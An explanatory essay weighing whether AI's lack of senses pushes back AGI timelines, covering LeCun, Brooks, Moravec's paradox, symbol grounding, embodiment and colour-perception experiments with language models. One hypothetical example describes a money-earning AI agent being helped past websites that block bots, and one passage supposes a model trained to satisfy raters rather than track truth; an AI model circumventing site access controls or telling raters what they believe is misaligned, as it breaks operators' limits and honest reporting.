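# AI without senses, and whether missing perception puts strong AI further off

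## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and it learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text across a sizeable share of what people have written. These pieces are called tokens, and each is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or write working code. Many current systems, called multimodal models, also take in images, sound or video.

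Several AI companies say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Definitions differ, notably on whether physical tasks count. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline, and forecasters often give it as probabilities across a range of years instead of a single date.

Some researchers think AGI is further off than common forecasts assume. They argue that general intelligence requires contact with the world through sight, hearing or touch, and that today's AI learns mainly from text and has little such contact.

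The claim is a family of arguments with no single founding paper. The best known comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The versions differ enough that an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Perception here means turning signals from the world, such as light, sound or touch, into information that a system can use. The argument then has four premises:

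1. General intelligence needs perception.
2. Current AI lacks it.
3. AI will be slow to acquire it.
4. Common forecasts leave this out.

The conclusion that AGI is further off than those forecasts predict depends on all four premises. If general intelligence can do without perception, a blind and deaf system could reach AGI on schedule, and capable robots would come later. If current AI already perceives well enough, the need for perception won't delay AGI.

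Developers work on many problems at once, so missing perception delays AGI only if it takes longer to solve than the other obstacles, such as lasting memory and reliability. If those take until 2035, solving perception in 2032 would cause no delay, however badly models see today, but solving it in 2045 would delay AGI by ten years.

The easiest premise to overlook is that forecasts have not already accounted for missing perception. A forecaster who expects machine perception to take until 2045, and predicts AGI in 2045 because of it, has no reason to change her date when she hears that machines perceive badly. This is true even if AI needs perception, lacks it and will be slow to get it.

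The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. A reader who gave each premise a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole set about 24%. The premises are probably not independent, since whatever makes perception hard to acquire may also explain why current AI lacks it. The figure therefore only illustrates how four plausible premises can make an implausible argument. Even if the argument fails, its conclusion could still be true, because AGI could come late for reasons unrelated to the senses.

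### What "lacks perception" can mean

People who say that AI lacks perception may mean any of three things. The simplest is that the system has no way to take in images or sounds. The second is that it learned most of what it knows from text, even if it can also take in images. The third is that it has never acted on the world. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by trying to lift things, and a system that has never pushed, dropped or lifted anything lacks that link between its symbols and the things they stand for. Philosophers call such a link grounding, and some of them hold that only a body that acts can supply it.

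A system can lack one of these and have another. Suppose someone gives a multimodal model a photograph of cardboard boxes stacked in a warehouse. The model correctly counts seven boxes, reads the word "fragile" on one and notices the forklift in the background, but it can only guess whether the stack will fall when the worker lets go of it. Its input channel works, and it may even be able to recite the textbook rule that a stack topples once its centre of mass passes the edge of its support. But it cannot apply the rule to these boxes, which a person who has stacked a few boxes can do.

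The example is invented, and either handling boxes or watching a lot of video of boxes falling might fix the fault. The opposite case also exists. A text-only model that runs a heating system has no camera or microphone, but it reads the temperature as a number and turns the boiler up or down, so its symbol "19 degrees" stands for something that its own actions change.

The distinction matters because the argument only works if "perception" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means having a sensory channel, the claim that current AI lacks perception was fair to the text-only chatbots of 2022 but is false of multimodal models. The claim is much easier to defend if perception requires action, but then the first premise has to say that general intelligence needs action in the world, which is a bigger and more disputed claim. People can easily switch between the two meanings without noticing,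 using babies who grasp and drop things to argue that perception is necessary, and then chatbots that learned from text to argue that AI lacks it.

### Moravec's paradox

Much of the claim's appeal comes from an old observation about AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers with comparative ease, but that matching a one-year-old at perception and movement was hard for them and perhaps impossible. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox. Engineers have struggled to build abilities that toddlers use without effort, and have often found it easier to build ones that tax educated adults. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that people find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could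 do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at the cat task until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these abilities, which work mostly below awareness. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find reasoning hard because it is new to them, and they are too good at seeing to notice how difficult it is.

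Brooks (2026) pointed out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that by the age of four, children can walk into a house for the first time, open a door whose handle works in a way they have never seen, and close it safely behind them. Humanoid robots that dance and somersault on stage could not do this when he wrote.

Moravec's paradox would strongly support the premise that perception will come slowly if it were a law, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that it is. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he noted that nobody has tested it. A test would plot a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and how hard it is for machines. Researchers, he argued, look only at the parts of that chart that interest them. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and tend not to discuss tasks that are hard for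 both, such as predicting stock prices. With those tasks left out, the rest will look like a paradox whatever the full chart would have shown.

He also gave computer vision as a counterexample. It was a standard example of the hard side until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. The advance came largely from using graphics chips to run them.

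This seems a good reason to stop treating the paradox as a law. Still, computers did take some sixty years longer to recognise cats than to multiply numbers. That history gives some reason to expect perception to be difficult, but very little reason to expect it to take any particular number of years, since computer vision stalled for decades and then improved quickly. The same essay also lends some support to another part of the claim. Narayanan speculated that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that it may be impossible to learn without the older mechanisms that underlie it. If so, general intelligence might need something like perception.

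### LeCun's version

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for helping to develop deep learning. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to start its AI research lab and left in November 2025. He has never denied that LLMs are useful. He told Wired that they are getting good at writing code, but "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", in remarks repeated in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that AI needs to understand the world intuitively, as babies come to, and that no robot can yet do what a cat can, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He supports this with a calculation that compares all the text on the public internet with what a small child sees.

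LeCun's wording varies in a way that matters for timelines. In June 2026 he allowed that building better language models could be one path, only "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). A month later he was again saying that LLMs will not lead to real intelligence, according to Dina's report from a Paris conference, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The first view implies a later date for AGI, while the second implies no date at all, because AGI would depend on somebody finding another approach, which could happen soon or take decades.

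LeCun is trying to build the alternative himself. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), grew out of a project inside Meta's laboratory, and he is its executive chairman. In March 2026, less than three months after it was founded, AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The backers included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, and Observer called it the largest seed round (a first round of outside investment) ever raised by a European start-up. LeCun held his views on LLMs well before the company existed, but he now has a large commercial interest in other people sharing them.

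AMI plans to build world models, internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. The reasoning behind them shows that LeCun objects to generative learning, the method LLMs use, in which a model learns by predicting the missing piece of data itself. This works for text because the next token comes from a fixed list, so the model can assign a probability to every entry. Video has no such list. The next frame of a street scene contains millions of values, and many of them, such as the exact flutter of each leaf, are impossible to predict. On its website, AMI Labs describes sensor data as continuous and noisy "whether it is obtained through cameras or any other sensor modality", and says generative methods do not work well on it.

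A world model like AMI's first compresses its visual input into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable detail. It then predicts the next summary rather than the next frame. If the model also takes a possible action as input, a planner can use it to compare several actions and pick the one with the best predicted result. LeCun's preferred design for this is V-JEPA, which learns from video, as described in Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026).

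So adding a camera to an LLM would not answer his objection. In his version the second premise becomes something like "current AI lacks a good way to learn from what its sensors deliver", which can be true even of a multimodal model that reads photographs well. He also faults LLMs for lacking persistent memory and the ability to plan.

LeCun's position fits awkwardly with the premise that progress will be slow. He has raised a billion dollars to build world models, which is a bet that the right method will work in a reasonable time. He is pessimistic about what most of the industry is doing but fairly hopeful about the problem itself. An argument for a long delay has to assume that his bet fails or succeeds late.

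His standard is also open to dispute. He wants systems that approach human level "not just in language, coding, or mathematics, but in everything", and he agrees that LLMs are strong in code, mathematics and law. Someone who defines AGI as a system that can do any desk job could accept nearly all of his observations about cats and babies without changing their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

### Brooks's version, and the dates

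Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, expects human-level AI to take a long time. He ran a research group at MIT and co-founded the company that has put about 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In the 1980s he set out to build machines that had only sensing and action, with no reasoning layer. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, an essay from about 2020, Brooks wrote that his timeline in expert surveys on human-level AI is usually "ten or twenty times longer" than that of the next most pessimistic person.

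The analogy compares current AI to the aeroplane, which changed the world and kept improving, and human-level intelligence to a place on the Moon. Better wings can't get anyone there, because the trip needs rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks added that nobody yet knows how strong the gravity is, so nobody can say how hard the rocket will be to build. The argument supports the conclusion that AGI is far off, but it doesn't involve the senses and leaves open whether perception is the missing invention.

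His dated predictions do involve bodies and senses. He published most of them on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since.

| Who, and when | What | Date given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, June 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Not next year (2027) | Observer |
| Brooks, January 2018 | An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 at the earliest | Brooks |
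| Brooks, January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest | Brooks |
| Brooks, March 2025 | Robot dexterity in real use that compares with human hands | After 2036 | Brooks |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 at the earliest | Brooks |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A robot that understands its own or people's existence as a six-year-old understands people's | Not before 2050 | Brooks |

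LeCun's entry rules out only one year, and many people with short timelines would also have said "not next year". The phrase it quotes comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who uses it for the powerful AI he expects soon. Most of Brooks's dates are lower bounds. "2048 at the earliest" is compatible with 2049 and with never, so these dates can't be averaged with forecasts that give a most likely year.

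In the summer of 2026, Brooks left the dates of his open predictions unchanged and counted two robotics predictions for 2028 as already safe because he saw no sign of the robots in question (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). He thinks his record is good and that when he has been wrong, he has mostly been too optimistic. He judges the predictions himself, and he keeps a category for achievements that resemble what he ruled out but, in his view, fall short of it. He puts Waymo's driverless taxis there because remote staff still step in to help them.

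Brooks's 2018 dates also predate LLMs, the technology that current timelines are about. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023, and he admits he had no idea it would be LLMs. His record is decent evidence about how slowly robots reach kitchens and front doors, but much weaker evidence about AGI.

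## Does general intelligence need senses?

The argument for late AGI starts from the claim that any general intelligence needs senses. Philosophers disputed versions of this claim long before computers existed. Aquinas thought that everything in the intellect came first through the senses, while Descartes thought the pure intellect worked independently of them. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) traces the dispute from these views to current debates about language models.

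Current debates are mostly about whether a machine that has only ever handled symbols could mean anything by them. That question is narrower than whether the machine could be intelligent, and most of the difficulty in using these arguments to forecast AI comes from drawing conclusions about intelligence from claims about meaning.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave the difficulty its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own when the program handles them only according to their shapes. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Every character she looks up is defined only by more characters. She could memorise the whole book and still not know that one of the characters means "horse".

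People can learn new words from dictionaries only because they already know many others. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) states that a learner must get the meanings of some words by a route other than definitions, and can then learn all the rest from definitions. It identifies direct experience through the senses and movement as the probable route. This is only probable because the dictionary example shows that learners need some source of meaning besides definitions, but not that the source must be the senses or movement.

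Harnad argued that the meaning of a program's symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Without people to interpret them, the symbols would only be shapes. He proposed tying the names of categories to sensory representations, using neural networks to learn the connection. He did not claim that a program without this grounding must perform badly, or that no machine could ever have meanings of its own. He was criticizing the AI of his time, which applied hand-written rules to symbols, but people still apply his argument to text in general. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) teaches that text is ungrounded, like other symbols, and that sensory input grounds the meanings of words.

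LLMs work differently from the programs Harnad had in mind. They turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of words used in similar contexts closer together. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think the old difficulty arises for LLMs too, because numbers that record how words relate to other words seem no better connected to horses than the dictionary is.

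The computational linguists Bender and Koller made the best-known case against language models in particular in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. In their story, two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it becomes extremely good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself.

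Bender and Koller use the octopus to support the thesis that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the marks or signals themselves, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. Because the thesis is a priori, it rules out learning meaning from form alone, whatever the size of the model or the amount of text.

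They also predicted that the octopus would sooner or later give itself away, for instance when one of the castaways asked how to build a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière dropped this prediction when they retold the story, because LLMs often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the castaways may never notice the octopus.

The thesis about meaning could be true even if the prediction is false, but only the prediction matters much for timelines. If the octopus can answer every message as well as a person would, including messages about things it has never seen, then a forecaster who wants to know when machines will do people's work doesn't need to settle the question of meaning. The thought experiment supports a later date for AGI only if the octopus would fail at something, and the failure originally suggested now looks like a poor example.

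### Can anything think without ever having sensed?

Chalmers reduces the case against language models to two premises, that they lack senses and that genuine thought requires senses. If both are true, language models don't think. He attacks the second premise, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. It holds that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or at some earlier one. The clause about earlier times allows for someone who loses her senses and goes on thinking.

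The thesis covers all possible thinkers, as an argument about AI requires. A version limited to human beings could be true even if the general one were false. Aristotle and Aquinas both accepted the human version but rejected the general one, because they believed that God and the angels think without senses.

The claim that thinking requires sensing also needs a definition of sensing. Seeing a tomato involves an input from outside, an experience of red and probably some picture-like representation in the brain, but these can occur separately. Chalmers counts any one of them as sensing, as well as the body's awareness of its own position and condition. This broad definition favors his opponents because it makes their claim easier to satisfy. To refute the claim, he has to describe a being that has none of these things and still thinks, which he calls a pure thinker.

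The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna came close to describing a pure thinker, a being that can think but has no capacity to sense. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that this man would still be certain of his own existence. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see and feel if circumstances allowed. Chalmers suggests a clearer case, an AI system without any inputs that thinks about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

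Nothing in that description seems contradictory. Chalmers takes this as a reason to believe that such a system is possible, unless somebody can give a specific reason why it isn't. One reason he considers is that every concept might consist partly of sensory experience. That is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he reads current research as showing that people represent abstract domains such as mathematics in a format that belongs to no particular sense. Another is that all thought might consist partly of connections to the environment, bodily processes or movement. In each case, he finds a good argument that some thinking depends on these things but a poor argument that all of it does.

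He calls his arguments quick and far from conclusive, and he allows that science might discover some hidden feature that links all thinking to the senses, at least in people. He rejects one reason for saying that language models can't think, but he doesn't address the other reasons or argue that the models do think.

Chalmers also concedes that a pure thinker would be limited. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or concepts of bodily action such as dancing. It would know space only as mathematics. It couldn't even have thoughts about Barack Obama or water, because nothing would connect it to either. Language would remove some of these limits. A system that reads "Obama was US president from January 2009" can start to have thoughts about Obama, since the writer's use of the name goes back, through other people's use of it, to the man. Language would help less with "red". Chalmers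 compares the system to Mary, a character in a much-discussed thought experiment, who has learned everything about the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can talk competently about red without knowing what it looks like.

This seems enough to cast doubt on the strictest form of the premise. If thinking about prime numbers doesn't require senses, it is hard to see why thinking about contract law or software must, given enough text about them. But even if a mind without senses is possible, nobody may know how to build one. The arithmetic machine in the argument starts out with its concepts, with no account of where it got them, whereas a neural network has to learn its concepts from data. Someone could therefore agree with Chalmers and still believe that sensory data is the only practical way to make a general intelligence, or much the quickest. That weaker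 belief would be enough to argue that missing perception puts strong AI further off.

### Borrowing other people's contact with the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a name can refer to its bearer through other people, and they work out how this would apply to a language model. They first complain, with some justice, that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things. It can mean connecting the word "dog" to actual dogs, to sensory images of dogs, to other words such as "pet" and "furry", to whatever both parties in a conversation take the word to mean, or to a database of facts about dogs.

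In their view, only the connection to actual dogs solves the problem of the dictionary. All the others link one representation to another. Harnad's proposed solution, which links words to sensory images, has the same problem, because something still has to make a stored image an image of dogs.

They illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and feels, and every movement they make, from birth. Millions of people have one. A neural network trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds, much as an LLM predicts the next token. It would richly link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of kicking. Yet it would have had no more direct contact with footballs than an LLM has, because both learn from records of people's interactions with the world.

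Drawing on work in the philosophy of mind, Coelho Mollo and Millière name two things that make a representation refer to something. One is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't enough by itself, because smoke doesn't refer to anything and can't be mistaken. The other is a history of selection or learning that gives the representation a function it can fail to perform. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex evolved because they respond to edges. When one of them fires and there is no edge in front of the eye, it misrepresents what is there.

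LLMs are causally connected to the things they write about through human writers. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their word for it still refers to it because they learned the word from people who learned it from others, back to someone who handled it. On this account, an LLM's word refers to it in the same way.

The job is harder to find. Predicting the next token doesn't qualify, because success at it depends only on what the text contains. Coelho Mollo and Millière look to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind ranked highly. People usually rank answers partly on truthfulness. A model trained this way has the job of giving answers that fit the facts, and a false answer fails by a standard outside language.

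The uranium half of this argument seems stronger than the RLHF half. The people who rank answers can only reward what they believe to be true, so a critic could say that the model's real job is to satisfy them. But the developers tell the raters to judge by truth, and a schoolchild also learns from teachers who are sometimes wrong. It would be odd to conclude that she learns to talk only about her teachers' opinions.

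If the argument works, a language model can refer to things without senses or a body, and adding cameras wouldn't by itself give reference to a model that lacked it. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether such a model understands anything. They concede that the imaginary recordings would contain far more information about how the world works than text does, and they expect that a network trained on them would speak more coherently than one trained on text alone. They regard this as a difference of degree, but it could still mean years of extra work, depending on how much of the missing information a general intelligence requires.

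### An agent with no body

The ability to refer to things falls far short of general intelligence, which involves getting things done. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) compares five published definitions of intelligence and concludes that a system satisfies all five if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. It then examines what each of these requires.

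Ma and Narayanan say that prediction requires no grounding, and they take the fluency of LLMs as proof. They argue that the other abilities do require it. A pure predictor has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another, so something outside its symbols has to make some outcomes better than others. To understand causes, a system must act and observe what changes. To learn from experience, it needs feedback on how its actions turned out. But in their view, none of this requires a physical environment. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level by trial and error in an environment that consists entirely of rules.

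Ma and Narayanan's main example is a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own software tools. Its goal is to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It offers to fix people's code and process their data, compares which kind of work pays best and does more of that. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets the model past websites that block bots, but all the ideas have to come from the model. The model has no body, and they argue that it doesn't need one.

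This agent still perceives in a minimal sense. Like the text-only model that controls a boiler, it receives signals from the outside world and finds out what its actions have changed. So Ma and Narayanan accept a version of the premise that general intelligence needs perception. Their version barely helps the argument that AGI is far off, because it is much harder to claim that current AI lacks perception in this minimal sense. A coding assistant that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again already has what they ask for, at least in rough form.

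They nevertheless expect AI to become intelligent first through embodiment, because a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world would be very hard to build. They also concede that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way to model physical intuition", meaning the everyday sense of how objects will behave. This is consistent with their argument because they don't count physical intuition as part of intelligence. A reader who does count it could accept nearly all their reasoning and still expect a long delay.

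### The case for action

Other researchers think an AI that cannot act in the world lacks something essential to general intelligence. The computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel argued in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that LLMs may get language right for the wrong reasons. People can tell that "The fridge is in the apple" is odd because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system with no experience of either could reject the sentence using a grammatical rule that allows "the apple" to be in "the fridge" but not the reverse. It would need an enormous number of such rules, but it could learn them by reading enough text. Spiegel conjectures that LLMs do something like this. If so, their fluency is poor evidence of general intelligence, even though fluency is decent evidence of it in people.

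Spiegel doesn't think that images and sound solve this. Developers often train a separate component for each kind of data, then join the components by mapping their outputs into a shared vector space. Early versions placed matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, close together in that space. But one photograph has many correct captions, and one instruction can lead to many different movements, so pairing them loses a lot of information. Later designs are less crude but still depend on separate components to turn the shared vectors back into text or pictures. Spiegel argues that this leaves the meaning of a concept scattered and possibly inconsistent. He would use one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, moving about and handling objects, and have them learn together by interacting with their surroundings.

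Much of this concerns how to build an AI system. It has less bearing on whether intelligence in general needs a body, and a better-integrated model might answer a good part of the objection without one. Agreeing that current models see badly also doesn't settle whether they must act. In *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, Sminchisescu (2026) agrees that attaching images, audio or video to a mainly textual model is not enough, and he considers perception an unsolved problem. But he also holds that passive observation can reveal a great deal about how the world is structured, because video already shows the consequences of actions.

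Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that even abstract planning depends on bodily facts. Planning a robot's route across a building, for example, requires information about whether the ceiling is high enough and whether the floor will bear the weight. They also argue that language is always somebody's interpretation of a scene, so a description that mentions toys on the floor suggests a mess. Some knowledge, they say, ultimately rests on bodily experience. People know that a banana of a certain shade is ripe enough to eat because others have eaten such bananas without harm.

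The banana example seems to support the opposite conclusion. Somebody has to have eaten a banana, but a language model can learn what they found, just as it learns what people know about uranium. The robot's route is a better example of a need for perception, because nobody has written down the ceiling heights of most buildings, so the planner has to find them out for itself.

No accepted test for AGI exists, so Tan and Jaiswal also argue that whether a system qualifies will depend on whether people are convinced. They expect most careful researchers to remain unconvinced until a robot has coped with the uncontrolled real world for a long time. They may well be right, but this would delay the announcement of AGI without necessarily delaying the technology.

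Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, object that LLMs are static, learning from a fixed collection of data that engineers have prepared. In their view, an LLM also has no stake in whether its output is true. They want agents that live in an environment, act on it and keep learning from the results. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports that neuroscientists led from the University of Southern California argued in the journal *Neuron* that the next generation of AI needs a sense of embodiment to reason better and more safely.

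Paolo and colleagues use "embodied" for anything that can perceive its environment, interact with it and learn from it, including a router that adapts to traffic on a telecommunications network. They add that a future assistant built on an LLM could count as embodied "within a symbolic realm". Ma and Narayanan would describe the same assistant as an agent without a body. The titles of the two papers contradict each other, but both groups want a system that acts, observes the result and learns, and neither requires it to have a robotic body. The call for embodied AI is therefore not evidence that AGI must wait for robots.

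### Kittens and people

Paolo and colleagues support their case with an experiment on kittens that Held and Hein published in 1963. Two kittens shared a carousel, which one controlled by moving while the other rode along. Both received the same visual input, but only the kitten that controlled its own movement developed normal vision. This is striking evidence that a kitten needs to act to learn to see, but weak evidence about what a machine needs in order to reason, because the experiment tested neither reasoning nor any system that learns differently from a kitten.

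Chalmers knows of no one who has lived from birth without any working sense, including the bodily senses, and he thinks it very likely that such a person would never come to think. The sense-thought thesis may well hold, then, for all actual human beings. But people learn from others only through sight, hearing or touch, so a child with no senses would also receive no language or teaching. Such a case couldn't show whether thought requires the senses themselves or the information that comes through them. An LLM, by contrast, has no eyes or ears but has received more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

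Blindness from birth is a milder and much more common test. People who have never seen practise law, write software and prove theorems, so human general intelligence doesn't depend on sight. Much like Mary in her black-and-white room, they also learn a good deal about colour from conversation and reading, for instance that ripe bananas are yellow and that drivers stop at a red light.

People can lose one sense, or even two, and keep general intelligence, but that doesn't show they could do without senses altogether. A blind child still has touch, hearing, balance and a body that moves. When she picks up a kettle she learns its weight, its shape and whether it is hot, and those experiences may ground many of the words she later hears applied to things she can't see or touch. Helen Keller was deaf and blind, but not from birth, and she could touch, smell and taste. No human case shows what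 happens when text is the only channel, so the nearest thing to a direct test is an experiment on a model that has learned from text alone.

### Understanding, and doing the work

The claim that AI needs senses to understand is different from the claim that it needs them to perform the tasks that count as general, but people who defend the premise often switch between the two. Harnad's dictionary and Mary's room concern understanding. A machine could lack a sighted person's understanding of "red" and still draft contracts for a year without an error traceable to that gap. A lack of understanding matters to a forecast of what machines will be able to do only where it affects their work.

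Whether general intelligence needs senses depends on which tasks it has to do. The forum post *embodiment is indispensable for agi* describes two standards. By one, AGI is a system as good as a human remote worker. Such a worker has to read charts and scanned forms, and perhaps follow a video call, so the system would need some way to take in images and sound, but it wouldn't need hands. The other is the coffee test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. A machine has to work out how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires sight, some control of force and a body that can open cupboards. The post itself defines AGI more broadly, as at least as good as a human in every respect, and the claim in its title follows almost immediately from that definition.

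Spiegel similarly starts his essay by requiring AGI to be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Tan and Jaiswal admit that one could define AGI by high-level learning, planning and reasoning, and leave movement to robotics. They resist this because one could exclude vision and language in the same way, until only abstract reasoning remained, and decades of early AI research showed how badly that simplifies the problem. This is a fair objection to a very narrow definition, but a much weaker one to "any job that a person can do at a computer", which keeps language and a fair amount of vision.

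An AI that can do remote work needs an input channel good enough for screens and documents, along with whatever physical common sense those jobs call for. General intelligence needs perception by definition if AGI must pass the coffee test, and AGI then can't arrive before a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

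## How much about the perceptible world can be learned from text?

A language model trained only on text has never seen a colour, but its training text includes many sentences by people who have. People write about violet curtains and purple curtains in much the same way because the curtains look much the same. Habits like this make the statistics of words partly reflect the relations among things, even when nobody sets out to describe those relations.

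If a model can recover very little about the perceptible world from those statistics, then learning mostly from text leaves it missing something basic. But if it can recover a lot, anyone arguing that AGI will come late has to say what is still missing and why general intelligence needs it.

### A colour circle from six numbers

Many of the experiments test whether a model places red correctly among the other colours, rather than what it knows about red by itself. In an invented example, a text-only model rates how alike two colours are, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Subtracting the rating from 1 gives a distance between the colours.

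| Pairs | Rating | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, blue and red | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Red and green, yellow and blue | 0 | 1 |

These can be turned into a map by placing red anywhere on a sheet of paper and green 1 unit to its right. Yellow has to be 0.7 units from both, so it can go above or below the line between them. If yellow goes above, blue must go below, because it also has to be 0.7 from red and green but 1 unit from yellow. Allowing for rounding, the four points form a square, and a circle drawn through its corners passes red, yellow, green and blue in that order. If the model rates orange at about 0.6 with red and yellow, and at a little under 0.1 with green and blue, orange lands on the circle between red and yellow. With more colours and messier ratings, a computer shifts the points until the distances fit as well as they can, a method called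 multidimensional scaling.

The circle is informative because it describes human vision as well as light. Wavelengths run in a line from violet to red, yet people see violet and red as fairly similar. A model given only the wavelengths would put those two colors furthest apart.

The map also shows only how the colours relate to one another, not what any of them looks like. If yellow and blue swap places, all six distances stay the same. A model could therefore get every rating right and, like Mary in her black-and-white room, still not know what it is like to see a colour.

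### Colours, tones and tastes

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text-only models that are tiny by current standards. They took the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples, and placed each name in a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. Then they extracted each model's vectors for the same names, for instance from sentences of the form "the skirt is red".

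The researchers compared the two sets of positions in two ways. First, they ranked pairs of colours by similarity. The models' rankings agreed only weakly with human vision, with a correlation of about 0.25 for the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA (0 is no relation, 1 a perfect match), and the agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Second, they fitted a linear formula to predict a colour's position from the word vectors. For BERT, the share of the variation it explained was 0.76 higher with the real colours than with shuffled ones.

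The baseline may be the most informative result. Counts of which words occur within one to three places of each colour name, with no neural network, scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same measure. The models did better, and larger ones tended to do better than smaller ones, but word counts alone recovered much of the colour structure from the text.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, tones, flavours and other stimuli. They first showed the models three example pairs with human ratings. They then collected ten ratings for every pair and compared the averages with people's judgments.

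| Domain | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (the sound quality of an instrument) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Four of the six sets of human ratings came from published research, so they could have been in the models' training data. The pitch and consonant ratings were new, and on these, GPT-4's ratings matched the human data about as well as one half of the human raters matched the other half. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so this doesn't prove that the wheel can be learned from text alone, but all three models' colour ratings correlated above 0.6 with people's.

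These figures probably overstate somewhat what the models know about perception. The prompts gave each colour as a hex code, which states its amounts of red, green and blue as numbers, so a model can do part of the task by comparing numbers. Pitch and loudness also have natural numerical scales, whereas a flavour or an instrument has only a name, and the scores for taste and timbre are much lower.

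Arithmetic on the codes can't explain everything, though. Russian has separate everyday words for dark and light blue, *siniy* and *goluboy*. When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same codes in Russian, it separated the two much as Russian speakers do, but drew the boundary in a different place. *Siniy* was its most common answer for 18 of the 330 samples, compared with 29 for people, and *goluboy* was its most common answer for 33, compared with 26 for people.

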